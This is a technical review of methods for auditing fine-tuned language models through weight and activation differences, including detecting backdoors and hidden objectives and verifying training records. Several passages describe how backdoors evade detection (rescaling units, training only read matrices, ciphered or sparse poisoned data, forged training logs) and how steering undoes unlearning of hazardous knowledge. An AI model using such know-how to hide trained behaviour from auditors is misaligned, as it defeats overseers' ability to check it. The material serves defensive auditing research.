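| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale words | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | negative judgements | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | refusal words | 7 | 4 | 44 |
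| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | refusal words | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A word for the behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 backdoored models. In the first four rows, the prompts alone cannot explain this, because the controls had the same prompts but different answers, and the words ranked far lower in them. This is good evidence that output directions reflect the text a model learned to produce.

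In the last row, when the trigger is present, the backdoored model complies and its control refuses, yet refusal words rank first for one and second for the other. Both fine-tunes changed how the model refuses, but decoding both signs hides whether each made refusal more or less likely. The pair resembles the two weapons models from earlier, one trained to answer and one to refuse, and an auditor with only the word lists would confuse them.

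The extra loss term changes the objective but not the training data, and it barely affected most of the rankings. Someone who saw whale words at rank 1 could not tell which of the two losses the developer had used. This is a strength for finding backdoors. Methods that compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text no longer found the whale words when the extra term was added, and in one of these methods the words' rank dropped from 1 to 8,582.

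Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers in the input directions, which are the right singular vectors of matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked every word by how closely its activation matched these directions. In the backdoors for harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. But it also ranked in the top three in the controls, where the trigger activated no behaviour. In the other two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead of the trigger, because the answers contain those words many times and answer tokens are also inputs. The input directions therefore reflected what the model had often processed, as the gradient calculation predicts.

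The weight-based method has serious limitations. A developer can reorder and rescale a layer's hidden units without changing what the model computes, and this moved the whale words from rank 1 to rank 101. Training only the matrices that read from the stream moved them to rank 261, since the matrices that write to it then don't change. Methods based on activations or outputs still found the whales in both cases. The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data, but in a realistic attack they might be a tiny fraction, and the strongest directions would then probably reflect the legitimate examples. All the results come from one training run per model, and the score requires knowing in advance which word to look for.

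Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their controls. A harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also have whale words at the top.

### Why output directions name topics

A simplified calculation shows why the output side can contain the targets and still give an auditor little more than a topic. Take SFT and a write matrix in the last layer, and ignore the final normalisation. The upstream gradient at token $t$ is $W_U^\top(p_t - e_{y_t})$. Let $f$ hold the share of targets that each vocabulary entry makes up, and let $\bar p$ hold the average probability that the model gave each entry. The average upstream gradient is then $W_U^\top(\bar p - f)$. Paired with the layer's average input $\bar x$, it changes the weights in proportion to

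$$W_U^\top(f - \bar p)\,\bar x^\top .$$

Decoding the left singular vector of this term gives scores proportional to $W_UW_U^\top(f-\bar p)$. These tend to be highest for words that were targets more often than the base model predicted. Because the targets determine $f$, the scores reflect the objective, but only through word frequencies. They may not show whether a model was trained to explain why a bridge is safe or why it isn't, since both kinds of text contain mostly the same words.

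In an earlier layer, the gradient has also passed backwards through the later layers. If $J$ is the Jacobian from that layer to the last one, and is the same for every token, the direct readout becomes $W_UJ^\top W_U^\top(f-\bar p)$, which need not resemble $f-\bar p$ at all. Multiplying by $J$ before decoding gives

$$W_U J J^\top W_U^\top (f-\bar p),$$

whose inner product with $f-\bar p$ can't be negative. This fits the finding that the J++-lens improved the ranking in all 12 settings. In reality $J$ varies from token to token, and a simpler average of it, the J-lens, often gave a worse combined ranking than no lens.

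Preference training could produce more informative words, because words that appear in both the preferred and rejected replies should partly cancel in the DPO gradient. The sign would still be missing. The five backdoors above were all trained with supervised learning, so they don't test this.

### Traces on unrelated text

The same term in the update should also affect text unrelated to the fine-tune. Nearly every token shares the offset $\bar x$, so the layer adds roughly the same vector, $W_U^\top(f-\bar p)$, to all of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports an effect of this kind. The researchers ran 10,000 web texts through a base model and its fine-tune, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it across texts at each of the first five token positions.

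They decoded the averages into words and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With the averages added, a model fine-tuned on baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method. A GPT-5 agent received both kinds of result and could question the two models. At working out the "broad finetuning objective", it was more than twice as successful as agents that could only ask questions, and its advantage on the finer details was more than thirtyfold. The tests covered 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

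Did the agent identify a goal or the subject matter? Three of its descriptions give different answers.

- For a model trained on false facts about baking, it described "technical culinary instruction", which is the subject matter. The grader gave this 3 out of 5.
- For a model trained on risky financial advice, it described a bias towards promoting risky, high-return strategies. That is a behaviour, and it received a 5.
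- For a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences alone, it described fine-tuning for cat-centred content. The training data contained no such content, but the description also received a 5.

The cat model is the best evidence that these traces can reveal more than the subject matter of the training text, because the word "cat" never appeared in that text. It also gives reason for caution about the grades, because an auditor who took the description literally would have been right about the preference but wrong about the data, and would have learned nothing about the loss.

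*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces to a concept that all the training samples share. When the researchers removed the shared difference, the model got worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well. The calculation above predicts this weakening. If only a third of the training tokens are about baking, the excess of baking words in $f-\bar p$ is roughly a third as large. The model can still learn the behaviour from the mixed data, so a missing trace doesn't mean the model is unchanged.

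Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get a stronger signal from the models' outputs. At each position in ordinary text, they take the 100 vocabulary entries whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each entry appears. This found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated data they tried, up to twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. In models with deliberately trained biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

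The method often recovers a topic or a format, although they describe it as revealing fine-tuning objectives. For a model trained on false claims about both baking and Python comments, they grouped the words into five clusters. One was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. These fragments were as easy to find as the baking words, although no developer had set out to teach the model capital letters.

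### Unwanted behaviour in weak directions

All the weight-based methods so far start from the strongest directions, assuming these matter most. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) adds to the evidence against that assumption. The paper studies shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the label in the training data. In a dataset of online comments, for example, mentions of certain identity groups coincide with toxic labels, so a model may learn to treat the mentions as toxic. The accuracy gap between the majority group of examples, where the shortcut tends to work, and the minority group measures how much the model relies on the shortcut.

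They fully fine-tuned three models on four classification datasets, then kept only the strongest directions of each update. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some cut-off reduced the gap by between 23 and 68 percent while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The best cut-offs kept 5 to 20 percent of the directions. Keeping the weakest directions instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between.

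The strong directions were thus enough for the task, but much of the shortcut depended on the weak ones, as did the lost refusals in Abro and Tahir's Qwen model. In a large matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 20 percent of the directions is about 180, so a list of the top 20 would include none of the directions that truncation removed.

However, strength doesn't always separate wanted from unwanted behaviour. Sun and Troitskii also trained a model on film reviews in which an inserted marker perfectly predicted the negative label. The model learned little except this shortcut, and truncation helped only by returning it to the base model, with accuracy rising from about 51 to 87 percent as the gap closed. They accept that some of the improvement on the other datasets may also be a partial return to the base model. Scaling down the whole update would help measure how much. They also chose each cut-off after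 seeing the results, which makes the reported reductions somewhat optimistic.

The ordering is still a problem for an audit, because the same objective produced both the strong directions and the weak ones. The loss on these datasets rewarded correct labels, and the shortcut helped to predict them.

### What steering can establish

Interventions can support the case for the strong directions. If changing activations along a direction changes what the model does, the direction matters, whatever its singular value. Zhong and Raghunathan removed each activation's component along the flagged directions. In the model that had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, this restored 77 percent of the original performance on biology questions and 39 percent on hacking questions, with little effect on MMLU. So the knowledge was still in the model, and the directions had been suppressing it.

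In the model that had unlearned harmful content, starting the answer with a compliant phrase produced no successful attacks on a set of harmful requests. Combining the phrase with steering along the directions raised the success rate to 82 percent. This increase shows that the directions contribute to the model's refusals, which a correlation between the directions and certain chats could not have shown.

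A direction can also mark a topic reliably without controlling what the model does with it. The monitor flagged 91 percent of completions about Harry Potter, but the Harry Potter model was the most resistant to steering. The monitor flagged only 36 percent for the biology and hacking model, yet steering worked well there. Steering is therefore a worthwhile test in addition to detection.

Removing a direction can also resolve the ambiguity in the refusal words. If the model then refuses again, training had pushed it towards compliance. The two weapons models, which a reader of the word lists would confuse, should respond to this test in opposite ways.

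None of this identifies the loss or the labels. A direction controls behaviour because of what the later layers do with it, and many kinds of training can push activations along the same direction. A developer could make a model compliant through SFT on compliant answers or through DPO with reversed preferences. A model can also become more compliant by accident. Abro and Tahir's training on pronouns made Qwen refuse less often, although nothing in the loss or labels concerned refusal. If steering restored those refusals, an auditor could correctly conclude that the behaviour had changed, but would be wrong to infer that the developer had trained for the change.

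## What can an auditor conclude about how a model was trained?

How much an auditor can conclude beyond a change in behaviour depends on what they have besides the two sets of weights. They might have text to run through the model, the means to train comparison models, checkpoints from training, or the developer's data and code.

### What each level of access can support

With only the two checkpoints, an auditor can tell whether one model descends from the other, how far each matrix moved, and whether the change has more structure than independent noise. The output directions may also suggest what the training answers were about. But because the early update depends only on the product $M\Sigma$, the auditor can't learn about either factor without assuming something about the other.

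One shortcut is to estimate the missing covariance from the update itself, as Hameed and colleagues do for model merging. This can't work as a test for an objective. Let $\Delta W = USV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition, with no singular value equal to zero, and take $\hat\Sigma = \Delta W^\top\Delta W = VS^2V^\top$. Whitening then gives

$$\Delta W\,\hat\Sigma^{-1/2} = USV^\top\,VS^{-1}V^\top = UV^\top,$$

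and all the singular values of $UV^\top$ equal 1. The auditor would find no outlier in any fine-tune, whatever its objective.

Labelled examples, meaning fine-tunes whose training is already known, can supply the missing assumption. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 4,760 fine-tunes that each bring up a hidden topic only after a secret trigger. They used 4,660 of them to train a LoRA adapter that makes such a fine-tune name its topic when asked. On the other 100, without the trigger, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for asking 20 ordinary questions. But the suspect model has to resemble the examples. Goel and colleagues also tried recovering the headline behind a set of news stories, and an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless for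 the other. Both tasks recover subject matter, so an auditor couldn't use either to determine which loss the developer used.

With probe text, the auditor can estimate $\Sigma$ at every layer and check whether incoherent errors on such inputs could have produced the update. Processing the text with the base model or the fine-tuned one makes little difference. Ruscio and Thompson found that the two models' leading input directions largely coincide, with an average cosine of about 0.89 in both Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, against about 0.1 for random subspaces. The choice of text matters more, and the auditor has to guess it.

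An auditor who can also train models can directly test whether a direction depends on the objective by training on the same text with different objectives. The result holds for the auditor's text and training recipe, and applies to the suspect model only to the extent that its developer used similar ones.

Intermediate checkpoints let the auditor separate the stages of training. In OLMo-2-7B, the read updates had a relative subspace fraction of 1.71 in the input subspace after SFT and 1.70 after SFT and DPO together, so the combined figure hid the effect of DPO. When Ruscio and Thompson subtracted the SFT checkpoint, the fraction for the DPO stage alone was 2.67.

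In the linear model, a second checkpoint can even tell inputs and objective apart. If the learning rate is constant, the updates after time $T$ and after time $2T$ satisfy

$$\Delta W(2T) - \Delta W(T) = \Delta W(T)\,e^{-T\Sigma}.$$

The required change $M$ cancels, so the auditor can solve for $\Sigma$ along any direction in which the weights moved. With $T = 0.01$, the weights move 37 percent as far in the second interval as in the first along a direction with variance 100, and 99 percent as far along one with variance 1. The auditor could therefore tell lopsided text from a lopsided task. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training and use Adam, so an auditor would need to know the learning rate schedule and could expect only rough agreement with the formula.

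An auditor who has the training data and code can read the loss and labels directly, and uses $\Delta W$ mainly to check that those records are accurate.

### The order of the tests

Some mistakes early in an audit make every later test meaningless, so the order matters:

1. Confirm that one model descends from the other, and count the entries of $\Delta W$ that are exactly zero. Otherwise the auditor may end up interpreting the difference between two unrelated models, or a pattern left by rounding.
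2. Compare the spectrum with independent noise of the same shape and size. This keeps the auditor from reading meaning into a direction that chance could have produced.
3. Whiten the update, to compare it with noise shaped by the inputs. Without this step, a direction that is merely prominent in the training text can pass for a trained behaviour.
4. Train matched controls. If the same outlier appears when the labels carry no information, it isn't evidence of what the labels rewarded.
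5. Keep the sign when comparing updates. An auditor who ignores it could accuse a developer of training the very behaviour that the training discouraged.
6. Weaken or strengthen the direction and see how the model's answers change, since the direction may only track a topic.

A high cosine between two sets of weights isn't always enough for step 1. Altaf found that the OLMo 2 1B SFT model has a cosine of 0.995 with its apparent parent, but also 0.991 with a checkpoint from an exploratory run outside the released model's history. If the weights are equal in size, the differences are about 10 and 13 percent of that size. Subtracting the wrong checkpoint would therefore give a larger update, and if the extra part is perpendicular to the real update, nearly half of the result's squared norm would be unrelated to SFT.

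Step 6 also needs a control, because changing the size of an update can change behaviour even if its directions stay the same. Altaf took the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and halved its weaker directions, which held 59 percent of the energy. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Shrinking the whole update evenly to the same total size raised accuracy by 3.4 points. An auditor who removes a direction should therefore also shrink the whole update evenly to the same total size and compare the results.

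Random edits of equal size are a good control for edits along a chosen direction. Ruscio and Thompson weakened the write matrices of Pythia-410M along directions that the unembedding associates with particular words. The log-probability of those words fell by 3.8 to 4.1, while random edits of the same size changed it by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. This is strong evidence that the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size.

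A negative result at any of these steps does not rule out a hidden objective if the developer knew the test and could train the model to pass it.

### A worked audit

A company buys a customer-service model from a contractor and worries that someone has trained it to answer questions about weapons. The company's auditor has the base and fine-tuned checkpoints and confirms that they match. For one 4096×4096 query matrix, the top singular value of the weight difference is $264\sigma$, well above the $128\sigma$ that independent noise would reach. Questions about weapons have by far the largest components along the corresponding right singular vector $v$. An auditor who stopped here might report that the contractor had trained the model to help with weapons.

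The auditor then estimates $\Sigma$ from ordinary web text and finds a variance of 4 along $v$, compared with 1 along an ordinary direction. Whitening with this estimate reduces the top singular value to $148\sigma$, which is still above the edge, so the accusation still seems to hold.

But web text contains few questions about weapons. The auditor runs a set of them through the base model and finds a variance of 64 along $v$. The second moment of a mixture is the weighted average of the second moments of its parts. If a fifth of the training text consisted of such questions, the variance would be

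$$0.8\times 4 + 0.2\times 64 = 16.$$

Noise shaped by inputs with variance 16 along $v$ has an expected top singular value of $264\sigma$, which matches what the auditor observed. Whitening with the new estimate leaves no singular value above $128\sigma$, so the outlier fails the test against input-shaped noise.

The auditor can now conclude that incoherent errors would explain the outlier if about one training text in five was a question about weapons. A contractor who trained the model to refuse such questions could easily have used that many. This doesn't establish that the model is safe, because a consistent signal of size $128\sigma$ along $v$ would add as much energy there as raising the variance from 16 to 20, which is the variance expected if weapons questions made up 27 percent of the training texts instead of 20. Unless the auditor knows that share to within a few percentage points,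 they could miss a signal of that size.

The auditor could also make a much larger outlier disappear by adding more weapons questions to the probe text. The auditor should therefore base the mixture on independent evidence, such as the contractor's documentation, or set it before looking at the spectrum.

Next the auditor trains several models on the mixture, some to answer the weapons questions and some to refuse them. Both groups develop an outlier near $v$, which confirms that the outlier doesn't depend on which behaviour was trained. The suspect model refuses the questions. It starts to answer some of them when the auditor removes the update's component along $v$, but not when the auditor shrinks the whole update by the same amount. So this component strengthened refusals, the opposite of the first interpretation. The auditor still doesn't know whether the contractor did this through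 SFT on refusals, through preference training or by accident.

### Subtracting paired fine-tunes

The auditor can also combine the two groups of controls by subtraction. Contrastive weight steering trains one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. The difference between their weights is

$$w = W_+ - W_- = \Delta W_+ - \Delta W_- .$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to a related model should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken the behaviour. An auditor can also take the cosine between $w$ and a suspect update, which is positive if the update points in a similar direction to $w$ and negative if it points in the opposite direction.

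The base weights cancel, and so does any change that both fine-tunes share, such as a common answer format or adaptation to the prompts. The answers, however, are different texts. Consider one position in a pair of training examples, with inputs $x_+$ and $x_-$ and upstream gradients $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$. Writing $\bar x$ and $\bar\delta$ for the averages over the pair,

$$\delta_+x_+^\top - \delta_-x_-^\top = (\delta_+-\delta_-)\,\bar x^\top + \bar\delta\,(x_+-x_-)^\top .$$

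The term with $\delta_+-\delta_-$ contains the difference in the error signals, and the term with $x_+-x_-$ contains the difference in the text the layer processed. At the start of training, the inputs are identical throughout the prompt, so the second term is zero there. It returns after the first word in which the two answers differ, because answer tokens are also inputs.

The subtraction therefore doesn't remove differences in length, tone and vocabulary between the two sets of answers. If one set consists of varied essays and the other of eight refusal templates, $w$ partly measures variety. Writing the answers in pairs, with similar length and wording, would reduce this effect.

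Subtraction doesn't remove the influence of $\Sigma$ either. The error term has $\bar x$ on its input side, so it is still largest where the shared inputs are largest. With DPO, swapping every label exactly reverses the first update, so subtracting one update from the other doubles it and keeps all the input directions that made the original hard to interpret.

Subtraction also leaves random differences between runs. If the two objectives push the weights equally far in opposite directions, subtraction doubles the signal but also increases independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by only $\sqrt2$. With only one pair, the auditor can't tell how much of $w$ is noise.

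### How different are two runs of the same recipe?

An auditor needs several runs of each control to answer this. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* shows what can go wrong with too few runs, although it measures activations instead of $\Delta W$. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a short list of active features, to find pairs of features, one in layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B and one in layer 22, that tend to be active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models is the fraction of their combined set of pairs that appears in only one of them.

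After 29 steps of SFT with LoRA, the models were 0.057 to 0.062 away from the base. SFT runs that differed only in their seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. All five SFT models were further from the base than any two of the four reseeded runs were from each other, so the effect of SFT was real. The effect of DPO was unclear, since three of four runs passed the same test after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60. None of the five GRPO runs passed, even though GRPO had improved accuracy on its task. The researchers treat this as a failure to detect a change, not evidence that there was none.

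The number of runs also limits how strong the evidence can be. Imagine that the base model is just one more run of the recipe. With $k$ reruns there are then $k+1$ interchangeable models, and at most one of them can be further from all the others than any of the others are from each other. The chance that this is the base is at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

however large the distances. Four reruns can therefore give a p-value no better than 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. The researchers later trained 20 SFT models, and all of them passed.

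The same limit applies when an auditor compares a suspect model with $k$ matched controls. It suits this comparison better because a model trained exactly like the controls would be interchangeable with them, whereas the base is not interchangeable with the runs that start from it. If the suspect is the odd one out among 20 models, the auditor can say with some confidence that its training differed from the controls', but the difference could be in the text or the learning rate rather than the objective.

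Comparing two groups of controls takes less compute. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the recipes make no difference, the chance that the two groups' distances from the base don't overlap is therefore at most 2 in 70. The distances of the four SFT runs and the four DPO runs didn't overlap at 29 steps. However, the DPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so the result distinguishes the two recipes but doesn't isolate the effect of their objectives.

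Recomputing the feature pairs on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as using a new seed did. In an earlier version of the analysis, which mixed GPU types, the number of DPO runs that passed rose with training, from zero to two to four. The trend disappeared when the researchers used one GPU type throughout, and they withdrew the claim.

When Altaf measured subspace overlaps on Qwen, two runs on the same kind of text reached only 0.26 to 0.32, while runs on different kinds of text reached about 0.2. The difference is small, so these overlaps are a poor basis for deciding whether two objectives match.

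### Checking the training records

A developer's records can replace much of this inference if they are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check them. The developer hands over the training data, the code and settings (including the loss function) and a series of checkpoints. The auditor reruns the training between two checkpoints and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. False labels or a false loss function would normally lead to different weights, so the rerun tests the objective along with the data.

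Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so lighter tests help choose which segments to rerun. A model fits text unusually well just after training on it, so its loss on each segment's data should drop at the right checkpoint. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, checking 1 percent of the data was enough to expose fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones. These checks would add about 1.3 percent to the compute used for training. The developer also has to derive the data order from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, which makes it hard to construct a false dataset that leads to the same weights.

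The method doesn't catch small additions of data, such as the examples for a backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training text during training, so nobody can specify the data in advance. Forgery is also a problem. *Proof-of-learning*, an earlier scheme that Choi and colleagues built on, also relies on logged checkpoints, and *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which attackers construct logs that pass verification using less computation than honest training.

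In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) require the provider to seal its records before the auditor randomly chooses which training steps to rerun. Their system reproduced training bit for bit over 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Exact replay could distinguish even losses that produce almost the same update. But random checks are likely to miss rare violations. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5 percent chance of catching a single falsified step, and a 41 percent chance of catching at least one if ten are falsified.

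Concentrating checks on steps with unusual losses or update sizes helps detect some violations. In training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 steps with a falsified learning rate but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. The system does not detect harmful data that the provider honestly records, because replay only checks whether the provider followed the stated procedure. Someone still has to judge whether that procedure was acceptable.

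A developer who wants to keep the weights and data secret can provide cryptographic proofs instead of disclosing them, but different proofs certify different things. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each training step was carried out correctly from proofs of a single property of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what loss the model reaches on them. Generating the proof takes about two minutes for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training was. But the proof doesn't show how the weights were produced, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same score.

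*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which comes closer to revealing the objective. The developer commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can later choose a calculation on the dataset and weights and request the result. In the weapons case, the auditor could ask what share of the training examples are questions about weapons, and how many of the answers to them are refusals.

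An auditor with direct access to the training records could establish more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that rerunning parts of a complete training record, in a data centre that both sides trust, could verify practically all properties of a training run. Those properties include the loss and the labels, but not the goals that the model ends up with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that even the goals a developer trained for are hard to verify, partly because models may not have precisely defined goals. Records might show that a developer trained a model on a particular written constitution, but checking this in practice, especially without exposing private data, is an open problem.

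### How much the training data helps

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, directly measured how much the training data helps an auditor. They adapted Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which a team had to find the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. Their auditor is an AI agent that doesn't know whether anything is wrong, so the test also measures false alarms. The agent audited eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes 20 times each, rating the risk each time.

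An agent that could only question the original and fine-tuned models had an AUC of 0.563, barely better than guessing. An agent that could only read the training data reached 0.849. The data could reveal a secret code or trigger phrase that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. Adding a safety test based on what the agent had learned from the data raised the AUC slightly, to 0.865. With only 13 fine-tunes, the difference between 0.849 and 0.865 means little, but the gap between 0.563 and 0.849 is large.

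Agents that cannot see the training data can still do well on some models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours. It named the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. How reassuring a failed audit is therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which the auditor is often trying to find out.

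Even genuine data can look harmless. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, the agent struggled to recognise attacks from the data alone when only 1 percent of the examples were malicious, when a cipher hid the harmful text, or when the data consisted of number sequences written by a misaligned model. An auditor could read all of those sequences and know the exact loss, but still be unable to tell from them what the model had learned.
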